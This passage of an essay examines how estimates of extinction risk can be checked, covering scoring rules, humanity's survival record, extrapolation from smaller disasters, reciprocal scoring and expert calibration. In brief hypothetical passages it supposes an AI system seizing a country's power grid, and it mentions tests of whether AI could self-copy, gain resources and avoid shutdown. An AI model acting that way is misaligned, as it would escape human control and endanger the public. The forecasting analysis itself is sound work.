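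Such lists also tend to leave out hazards for which study has not produced an agreed number. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. In one dispute, over whether experiments on influenza could start a pandemic, two papers used the same simple model and reached answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Beard and colleagues also mention an estimate for supervolcanic eruptions that people who study extinction risks still cite widely, even though it is higher than most others, including some from specialists, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic.

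Some of the early numbers were partly advocacy. NASA's managers had a programme to defend, and the physicists who called the collider bounds comfortable wanted the experiment to go ahead. Beard and colleagues also describe an analyst of nuclear war who openly selected his evidence so that he wouldn't seem alarmist. Such numbers are only indirect evidence of how people judge a danger they don't understand, because they reflect what people wanted others to believe.

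Only three of the cases concern extinction. The estimate fell in all three, but any hazard that had killed everyone would be missing from the list. If a civilisation faces ten hazards in turn, each with a 10 percent chance of wiping it out, it has about a 35 percent chance of surviving them all. If it does survive, its historians will find ten predictions of a 10 percent risk and no disasters, and might conclude that their ancestors worried too much, even though every estimate was right. Reactor accidents and rocket failures leave survivors to count them, so the record for those hazards can include estimates that were too low as well as too high.

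The cases are also barely relevant to the critics' main complaint, that people give a risk a probability of at least 1 percent because they know very little about it. Astronomers calculated the 3 percent for 2024 YR4 from observations. The only people in these cases who judged a risk to be around 1 percent were the Shuttle engineers, who knew their machine well and were roughly right.

### What separates the falls from the rises

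There is still a pattern, though six cases are too few to put much weight on it. Each fear that faded was about a single physical process that researchers could calculate or observe. They could observe asteroids directly, and they could check other conclusions against natural processes, since stars have heated nitrogen and cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years.

The estimates that proved too low were about machines people had designed. Each depended on knowing everything that could go wrong, and in each case people missed or underrated something, such as the effect of cold on the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters, the ways operators could misread a stuck valve, or the behaviour of lithium-7. Overlooking a way a machine can fail makes it look safer than it is. Teller, by contrast, at first overestimated the danger to the atmosphere because he hadn't yet fully accounted for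 the ways hot air loses energy.

The estimates also had different starting points, since those that fell began with someone raising an alarm and those that rose began with someone offering reassurance. Learning more tends to weaken extreme claims of either kind, so part of the pattern would appear even if machines and natural processes were no different.

By these standards, AI has more in common with the Shuttle than with an asteroid. People design it, it can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and no natural event has already tested whether it is safe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the methods used for asteroids don't carry over to AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance rather than a physical system. But the Shuttle and reactor estimates were for accidents, and an AI accident would have to go much further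 to kill everyone. People may overestimate the risk of extinction from AI because they overlook something that would prevent it, as Teller did at first when he considered whether the atmosphere could ignite, or underestimate it because they miss a way for AI to fail. Comparing AI with past hazards doesn't tell us which of these omissions has the larger effect.

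## How many forecasts would it take to detect overestimation?

Since past hazards don't tell us whether people overstate the danger from AI, a critic might examine the forecasters' records instead. If someone keeps giving a 1 percent chance to events whose real chance is one in a million, a long enough record should show it. Errors by a factor of thousands are much easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They calculate that the record would need about a hundred million forecasts under one scoring rule and a trillion under another, and conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable". But their calculation concerns an unusual comparison in which most of the errors are small.

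### What the two scores punish

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 20 percent chance. The Brier penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, which is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. The logarithmic penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is 1.61 if it rains and 0.22 if it stays dry.

Both rules are proper, which means forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they actually believe. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper rule. Under that rule, someone who thinks rain has a 20 percent chance would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so and only 0.20 for saying zero.

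The two proper rules penalize a forecast of zero very differently if the event happens. The Brier penalty is 1, its maximum, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks the Brier score is far too lenient here. If an event really has a 10 percent chance, the Brier score on average ranks a forecast of zero above one of 25 percent, even though zero means the event is impossible and 25 percent is only somewhat too high. Jewson recommends the logarithmic score and claims that it ranks 25 percent above zero in every sample. That isn't quite right, because a forecast of zero has a perfect score under both rules until the event happens. For an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, about 90 percent of records with 100 forecasts would contain no occurrence.

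The table shows how much each error adds to the average penalty, compared with stating the true chance.

| True chance | Forecast | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| 1% | Zero | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 50% | 57% | 0.0049 | 0.010 |

Under the logarithmic score, stating a one-in-a-million risk as 1 percent lowers a forecaster's expected score by about as much as saying 57 percent for a fair coin toss. The penalty is small because the event almost never happens, and the forecaster gave 99 percent to it not happening. The reverse error, stating a 1 percent risk as one in a million, lowers the expected score about eight times as much.

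### F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of every event. F always states it, and G does too, except that G never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts we would need from each to have a 95 percent chance that F gets the better score.

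G's floor is ε = 0.01. G is wrong only about events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, G's extra penalty is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the extra penalty is of order ε² (about one in 10,000) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (about one in a million) under the Brier score.

Scores vary by chance much more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). To make this smaller than the difference between F's and G's scores, *N* has to be of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives the hundred million and the trillion forecasts.

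This derivation leaves out constant factors. If we put them back, the average logarithmic difference is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, and the variance of a single score is 0.25. F has a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead when the average difference is 1.645 times its standard deviation, so with separate sets of events

*N* = 2 × 1.645² × 0.25 / 0.000025²,

which is about 2 billion. The same calculation for the Brier score, with an average difference of ε³/3 and a variance of 0.039, gives about 2 trillion. For the comparison they describe, then, Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is too low.

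### The same events

This comparison is strange, though, because F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck comes from events with probabilities near the middle of the range, where F and G would give the same probabilities, but one of them may have had more surprises. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with a related problem on a site where people choose their own questions and could get good Brier scores by choosing easy ones. It therefore compares each score with other people's scores on the same question.

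If F and G forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability *p* is at least 1 percent, and the luck cancels out. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give the mean and variance of the difference between two forecasts of one event. Averaging over *p* from 0 to ε gives an average logarithmic difference of

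∫ [*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))] d*p* ≈ −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4.

Nearly all the variance comes from the few unlikely events that happen, when F loses to G because F gave them a lower probability. It is approximately

∫ *p* [ln(*p*/ε)]² d*p* = ε²/4.

The mean and the variance are both about 0.000025, so the number of forecasts needed is

*N* = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000.

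For the Brier score, the mean is ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, which gives about 81,000.

| Comparison of F and G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, without constants | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |

The figures in the last row are slightly too low because they are based on a bell curve, which approximates the total difference less accurately when only about five of the relevant events would happen. With that many forecasts, F's chance of coming out ahead is closer to 93 percent than 95.

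Even 100,000 forecasts is more than most people make in a lifetime, but only about 1,000 of them help distinguish F from G. The two tie on the rest, so an evaluator could keep only the events to which G gave exactly 1 percent. G's forecasts imply that about ten of those 1,000 events will happen, while F's imply about five.

The thought experiment also contains very few large errors. The true probabilities are spread evenly, so half of the events below 1 percent have a true chance above 0.5 percent, which G overstates by less than a factor of two. Only one event in a million has a true chance of one in a million or less. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to show that a forecaster could "massively overestimate tail risks" without anyone noticing, but their figures mostly measure how hard it is to notice a small exaggeration among many unrelated forecasts.

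### When the truth is one in a million

A critic of extinction estimates worries about much larger errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent probability to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1 percent were right every time, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, which is low enough to reject the forecaster's figure by the usual 5 percent standard. If the true probability of each event were one in a million, the chance that none would happen is 99.97 percent, so the test would almost always detect the error.

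The logarithmic score leads to the same answer. As Jewson explains, it is the logarithm of the likelihood, the probability that a forecaster gave to everything that happened. Each non-occurrence costs someone who said 1 percent about 0.01 more than someone who said one in a million. After 300 of them the gap is 3, which means that the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of about 20. The penalty per event is tiny, but there is almost no luck to hide it. (A single occurrence would cost the lower forecaster an extra 9.2, enough to cancel more than 900 non-occurrences.)

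Showing that 1 percent is too high is much easier than showing that one in a million is right. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, we can reject any probability above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 300 such trials, we could reject probabilities above 1 percent, but the true chance could still be 0.5 percent or one in a billion. Ruling out everything above one in a million would take about three million trials without an occurrence. We might not get such a run even if the true chance were exactly one in a million, because the event would then happen three times on average in that many trials.

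Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, there is about a 74 percent chance that none of 300 events forecast at 1 percent will occur, which would expose the error. If the true chance is 0.5 percent, that falls to about 22 percent. Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake forecasts for 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other a third of that. Even when the higher forecast was exactly right, the Brier score couldn't distinguish between the two in 79 percent of cases, and the logarithmic score couldn't in 70 percent.

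People can also test a range. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. A forecaster who always says "0 to 100 percent" passes whatever happens. One who says "1 to 99 percent" for each of 300 events predicts that between 3 and 297 will happen, and fails if none do. We could test Hinton's range this way if it applied to 300 comparable dangers instead of one.

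### Flaws in the record

These sample sizes assume that the events are independent and that somebody records every outcome correctly. Three hundred forecasts of whether different banks will fail this year might all depend on whether there is a financial crisis. If so, a year without a crisis is little more informative than the outcome of a single forecast.

Errors in recording outcomes favour G. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* analyses a similar thought experiment, except that the cautious forecaster also never goes above 99 percent and a small share of the outcomes are recorded wrongly. If that share is 0.5 percent, a forecaster who never goes below about 1 percent gets the best logarithmic score. By the same formula, G beats F on average once more than about 0.25 percent of the outcomes are wrong, and more forecasts then make G more likely to win. One automated system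 that looked up the answers to forecasting questions got 1 to 5 percent of them wrong.

This is a better argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion than their own. With a 1 percent error rate, 300 events that never happened would produce about three false reports that they had, the same number we would expect if forecasts of 1 percent were correct. But if the events are disasters, three reports are easy to check by hand.

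An evaluator who scores forecasts before their deadlines could also miss a real overestimate. Suppose people give a 1 percent chance to each of 1,000 events happening within ten years. After five years, five of the events have happened and those questions have closed, while the other 995 are still open. If the evaluator counts only the closed questions, every event happened, so the forecasts look far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulated a forecaster who knew every probability exactly, and found that even this forecaster's probabilities looked too low when only the early outcomes counted.

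### Calibration in the tails

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with forecasts that give a probability to every possible amount of something, such as tomorrow's rainfall. The tail of such a forecast covers the extreme amounts. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate a correct forecast from one with a badly wrong tail, because some forecast with a wrong tail will always have an expected score as close as you like to the correct forecast's.

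The proof mixes two forecasts. Suppose the true chance of a metre of rain in a day is one in a trillion. A forecaster mixes the correct forecast with one that puts the chance at 100%, giving the second a weight of one in a million. The average score hardly changes, but the forecast chance of a metre of rain is about a million times too high.

This result concerns only the average score, so it doesn't prove that overestimated tails are undetectable. An evaluator can also examine the tail separately. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a high threshold, then checking whether rainfall exceeds it as often as the forecasts imply and whether the amounts above it are spread as forecast. Forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still fail either check.

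They tried this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. Two methods of correcting a weather model's output had average scores within about 1 percent of each other. The method with the slightly better score gave very heavy rain much too low a probability, and it clearly failed both checks at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres. The other method had only borderline failures. The tests treated every forecast as independent, but neighbouring stations often get the same storm, so the result is probably less certain than the tests suggest.

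That error was an underestimate, but the checks would reveal an overestimate just as well. The checks only work if there are extreme events to count. About one day in 200 at a typical station brings more than 15 millimetres of rain, which gave Allen and colleagues roughly 400 cases. They couldn't have tested a forecast of a one-in-a-million downpour this way.

### No class of extinctions

Gross overestimation is therefore detectable when a forecaster makes a few hundred forecasts about comparable, independent events. Extinction forecasts don't meet this condition, because a person's estimates for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens are only a handful, and the causes of these risks overlap. The record can also never contain an extinction, because no one would survive to record it.

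An evaluator could use other events to check whether a forecaster habitually avoids probabilities below 1 percent. If the forecaster gave each of 300 dams a 1 percent chance of failing this year and none failed, we would have a weak reason to distrust the same person's 1 percent for extinction. The reason is weak because someone can be careless about dams and careful about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about good records. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it.

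### Does it pay to aim high?

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is rational for forecasters to report the high end of their range, but a proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting the mean. How much a forecaster loses by reporting the high end depends on the rule.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of some event is equally likely to be one in a million or 1 percent. Reporting the mean, about 0.5 percent, gives the lowest expected logarithmic penalty, 0.0315. Reporting 1 percent raises the penalty to 0.0330, while reporting one in a million raises it to 0.0691, an increase about 24 times as large. A forecaster who doesn't work out the mean therefore has a reason to err on the high side. The Brier score provides no such reason, because both errors raise its expected penalty by the same amount.

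Other ways of rewarding forecasters favour answers that are too low. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, forecasters have a reason to choose answers that could beat everyone else's, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes a contest winner who admitted to doing this. If the questions concern 50 independent events with a 1 percent chance each, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who says one in a million every time will beat a rival who honestly says 1 percent. Serafini and colleagues found a similar fault in a score that researchers had used to rank earthquake forecasts. The score is calculated as if forecasters were gambling for one another's stakes, and when most of them overestimate the chance of an earthquake, a forecaster can expect a better score by giving a probability well below the true one.

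If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to impose the infinite penalty that is supposed to push estimates up. If it survives, a forecast of zero gets a perfect score. A forecaster who cared only about their score would therefore forecast zero, whatever they believed.

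## How can an extinction estimate be checked without waiting for the outcome?

Nobody can score an extinction forecast afterwards, so researchers have looked for evidence they can collect now. Some of the firmest is humanity's survival so far. Surviving one century is weak evidence about whether the risk was 1 percent or one in a million, but surviving thousands of centuries is strong evidence. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction had been a constant 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 12 trillion.

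### The survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's survival so far to set a limit on the natural risk of extinction. If the annual extinction rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). If humanity has existed for 200,000 years, a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year would have given it a 10 percent chance of lasting this long, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 would have given it a one in a million chance. They conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

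The table converts their limits to risks per century. The longest record treats the whole genus *Homo* as one lineage.

| Record of survival | Risk per century that gives a 10% chance of surviving this long | Risk per century that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| 315,000 years | 0.073% | 0.44% |
| 2 million years | 0.012% | 0.069% |

Even the most cautious limit in the table is below 1 percent, so a 1 percent estimate of the chance that natural causes will kill everyone this century is almost certainly too high. The XPT participants' estimate for asteroids and other natural causes, 1 in 25,000 by 2100, is below every limit in the table. It could still be much too high, because the survival record only gives an upper limit on the risk.

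One objection is that our long record of survival may reflect luck, since nobody would be here to date the fossils if our ancestors had died out. If any species like ours needed exactly 195,000 years to develop science, every species that got that far would find at least 195,000 years of survival behind it, whether the danger was large or small. Only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record would then be evidence about the risk, and a species facing a 1 percent risk of extinction per century has a 60 percent chance of surviving that long.

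Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the timing can't be that rigid. In one of their models, species develop science by chance, which would take a million years on average, but they typically last only 1,000 years. Hardly any would develop science, and the few that did would do so unusually early, with about 1,000 years of history behind them. A species with 200,000 years of history can therefore infer that its risk was low. In this model, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however long science takes to develop on average.

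The objection holds only if early science was almost impossible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. (The paper gives one in 200 million, apparently by mistake.) Anyone who explains our survival by luck on that scale has to believe that science was even less likely to arrive quickly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that belief is overconfident. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe and western Asia. But farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that climate partly determined the timing.

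Other evidence is less affected by the fact that we happened to survive. The highest cited estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is equivalent to about 0.018 percent per century. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. It would be odd for all this evidence to suggest a low natural risk if the natural risk to humans were really high.

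The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. For nuclear weapons, the record starts in 1945. After 81 years, the same method and the looser standard rule out only an extinction risk above about 2.8 percent a year, or 94 percent per century. For AI systems more capable than people, there is no record. Our ancestors' survival is still some evidence about dangers that are partly natural. For instance, a natural disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year only if modern conditions, such as air travel, had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors.

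Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also argue that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If 0.1 percent of nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious annual limit for natural risk. But Kennedy's odds are one man's impression of an exceptionally dangerous year, and the 0.1 percent is an illustration, so this argument relies on the kind of guess that the rest of the paper avoids.

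### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Some dangers have killed many people without coming close to killing everyone. Analysts can measure how quickly these disasters become rarer as the death toll rises, then extend the trend to extinction. Astronomers use the same method to estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from small ones.

titotal tried it for terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The death tolls followed a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously.

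The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line curves down very slightly, the answer could be at least a thousand times too high. The study also found that the slope's exponent had varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the probability by a factor of more than 10 billion.

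The choice of curve can matter even more than its slope. Beard and colleagues mention researchers who assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, and another who assumed an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. If 10 percent of a hazard's events kill more than 1,000 people and 1 percent kill more than 10,000, both curves can fit those figures exactly. Under the power law, one event in 1,000 kills more than 100,000 people, and about one in 100 million kills 10 billion, which is more than everyone alive. Under the exponential curve, the chance of even 100,000 deaths is one in a trillion. Someone with records of only the smaller events might not be able to tell which curve is right.

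Extrapolating from past events also assumes that larger disasters happen in the same way as smaller ones. That is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for terrorism, because nobody could kill eight billion people by building more bombs of the kind in the database. An attacker would need something else, such as a pathogen that spreads by itself, and the records contain almost no information about how likely that is. titotal expects that a similar trend line for deaths caused by AI would give a very low probability of extinction, but that line would describe today's systems rather than the ones people worry about.

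Gordon Woo, a catastrophe-risk analyst whom Beard and colleagues cite, suggests adding near misses to the record, because very rare events are likely to be missing from a short history. This gives analysts more cases, but they then have to judge how close each one came to disaster.

### Rewarding agreement

A different approach is to reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer they get. The prizes can be paid once both groups have submitted their forecasts, without waiting until 2100.

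Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. People who want to match each other's answers without talking need an obvious answer to settle on. If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the obvious choice is the most accurate answer they can find.

But forecasters could settle on an answer that takes less work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too to match her answer. The argument also assumes that everyone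 who does the work will expect the others to reach the same result.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked nearly 1,300 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of Covid deaths in India. They told one group that prizes would go to those closest to the actual outcomes, a second that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of possible values, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

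The experiment shows that the method can motivate people as well as ordinary scoring does, at least when they can look up useful data. People forecasting oil prices start from a current price that everyone can see. But people forecasting extinction from AI may find it easiest to settle on a number they have already heard, such as the 5 percent in the XPT's background material.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated US Covid deaths under 13 possible policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were too low. In August 2020 the pooled median was about 280,000 deaths for that year and 110,000 for 2021. Just under 379,000 people died in 2020, and another 317,000 had died by late September 2021. The 2020 figure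 was still within the range the forecasters considered plausible.

The main weakness of this method is that it does not penalize an error everybody shares. If the right probability of some disaster is one in a million and everyone believes it is 1 percent, they will all predict 1 percent and get perfect scores. Someone who correctly reported one in a million would get the worst score in the group.

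The payoff formula in the 2021 paper makes the size of this incentive clear. Let *α* be how much a forecaster cares about being right, and let *π* be the strength of the reward for matching the others. The best forecast to submit is

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*).

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01 percent, expects the others to average 3 percent, and has *π* nine times as large as *α* should report about 2.7 percent. Karger and colleagues respond that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias in one another. But those records cover fairly common events, so they provide little evidence about whether people overstate a one-in-a-million risk. In a survey after the Covid study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they described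 the difference as small.

The XPT used this kind of scoring for its long-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction, from every source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. They also gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when the outcome won't come soon enough to prove them wrong.

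A critic can fairly count poor predictions of what other forecasters believe against the high estimates, but they are weak evidence. Misjudging other forecasters is a different error from misjudging AI. People also often assume that others think as they do, and in percentage points that mistake is larger for people with high estimates. The participants' median for extinction from AI was 1 percent. Someone who believed 20 percent and expected others to agree would be off by 19 percentage points, while someone who believed 0.01 percent and did the same would be off by less than one. A squared penalty, as in the 2021 experiments, would be about 370 times as large for the first person. Measured as a ratio, though, the second person would be further from the median.

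### Looking for earlier signs

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that should change people's estimates. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose testing how well people predict which questions others will find informative, so that tournaments can focus on those questions.

An invented example shows how much a warning sign could change an extinction estimate. Suppose the sign is an AI system seizing control of a country's power grid by 2030 and holding it for a week. If the chance of this is 50 percent when AI is going to cause human extinction by 2100, and 5 percent when it isn't, then seeing the sign multiplies the odds of extinction by 10. Not seeing it by 2030 multiplies them by 50/95, or about 0.53.

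| Estimate before 2030 | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.53% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.0053% |

Both people should revise their estimates a lot, but the higher estimate will still be about a hundred times the lower one whether or not the sign appears. The sign is also weak evidence about whose original estimate was right. The person at 1 percent should have given it a 5.45 percent chance of appearing, and the person at 0.01 percent a 5.00 percent chance, so its appearance favours the first person by a factor of only 1.09. It would take two independent signs of this strength to raise the 0.01 percent estimate to 1 percent.

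A sign can distinguish much better between the worried person's view and the sceptic's if they disagree about how likely the sign is. If the worried person gives the power-grid seizure a 40 percent chance and the sceptic gives it 2 percent, its occurrence favours the worried person's view by a factor of 20. Even then, it most directly supports that person's forecast for the next few years. The sceptic may have been wrong about how soon AI systems could seize a power grid but right that they would never kill everyone.

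In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a method, called conditional trees, for finding questions whose answers would change a forecast. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 under each possible answer to a question. A question is more informative if its answer is expected to change that probability more. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

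That is a large improvement, but it is measured against questions that other people had written for other purposes. It also depends on what eight people said they *would* believe. I invented the 50 and 5 percent in my power-grid example, and a forecaster's own numbers are also guesses. If someone overestimates how strongly a sign points to extinction, the mistake will pass through the tree into the final estimate.

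The institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, published in 2024, to look for signs that would bring two opposing groups closer together. The participants were the 22 worried and sceptical people it had asked about the next 1,000 years. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

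The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between estimates by only about 1 percentage point. Even a well-chosen question may therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved, apparently because much of it concerns what happens after 2030.

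More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. They include questions on AI's effects on employment and the economy, the use of nuclear weapons, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Experts and superforecasters both expected about two such emergencies. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to see whether the most accurate forecasters over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from the rest, since accuracy on the first questions had no clear link with those views.

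Humanity's survival until 2030 would be almost no evidence of whether experts or superforecasters are more accurate, since both groups thought extinction by then very unlikely. The results of the questions about employment and AI progress could show much more clearly which group is more accurate, but only about the steps that come before any catastrophe.

### Testing the experts first

If a forecast can't be checked, the people making it can still be tested on questions with known answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on such questions. Risk analysts have used it for hazards such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Before giving their opinions on the real problem, experts answer questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. For each quantity they give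 a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50 percent chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one.

With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low value, about one above the high value and the other 18 in between. If an expert has two below, two above and the other 16 split evenly around the middle value, a statistical test gives a probability of about 0.62 that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. For an expert who sets the limits too close together and has six answers outside them at each end, the probability is about one in a million. Cooke's method uses these probabilities as calibration scores and multiplies each by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are. It can give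 no weight to experts below a chosen calibration threshold, which would exclude the second expert however narrow the ranges were.

Doing well on test questions with known answers is a better reason to trust an expert than fame or confidence. For extinction, though, the analyst has to find questions that measure the relevant skill. A biologist might know the death rates of past epidemics very well but have no special ability to judge whether an engineered virus could reach every isolated community. Twenty questions answered with 5th and 95th percentiles also can't show whether an expert can tell a probability of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

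In their review of methods for estimating existential hazards, Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured ways of consulting experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which people give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Beard and colleagues also grade each kind of method from "very low" to "high" on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use by small research groups, and usefulness for decisions, and they find none that is best for every purpose.

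Beard and colleagues grade the doomsday argument "very low" on everything except ease of use. It treats us as if we were at a random point in human history, which gives a 2.5 percent chance that we are in the last fortieth of it. If 200,000 years have passed, that means a 2.5 percent chance that fewer than about 5,100 remain. The same reasoning puts the chance of extinction in the next century at about 0.05 percent. Another version of the argument gives 20 percent, 400 times as much. Beard and colleagues still think such arguments can help in choosing a starting probability, which matters more for extinction than for most subjects because there is so little evidence to correct it.

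Beard and colleagues also note that most estimates, whatever their method, assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect that this generally makes the estimates too high, because it leaves out future inventions and better policies, though economic growth could also make the world more fragile. A high estimate may also persuade people to act. If a forecaster says 10 percent and governments respond by reducing the danger to 1 percent, the later figure doesn't show that the first was wrong.

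Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, replied to the review in 2020. He reassessed its ten methods and found that the easier ones generally gave worse results, so better estimates would require more work. He also argued that analysts should start with the decision someone has to make, because that decision may not require a probability of extinction. A country that can cheaply reduce false alarms in its nuclear warning system has good reason to do so whether the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone is 1 percent or one in a million.
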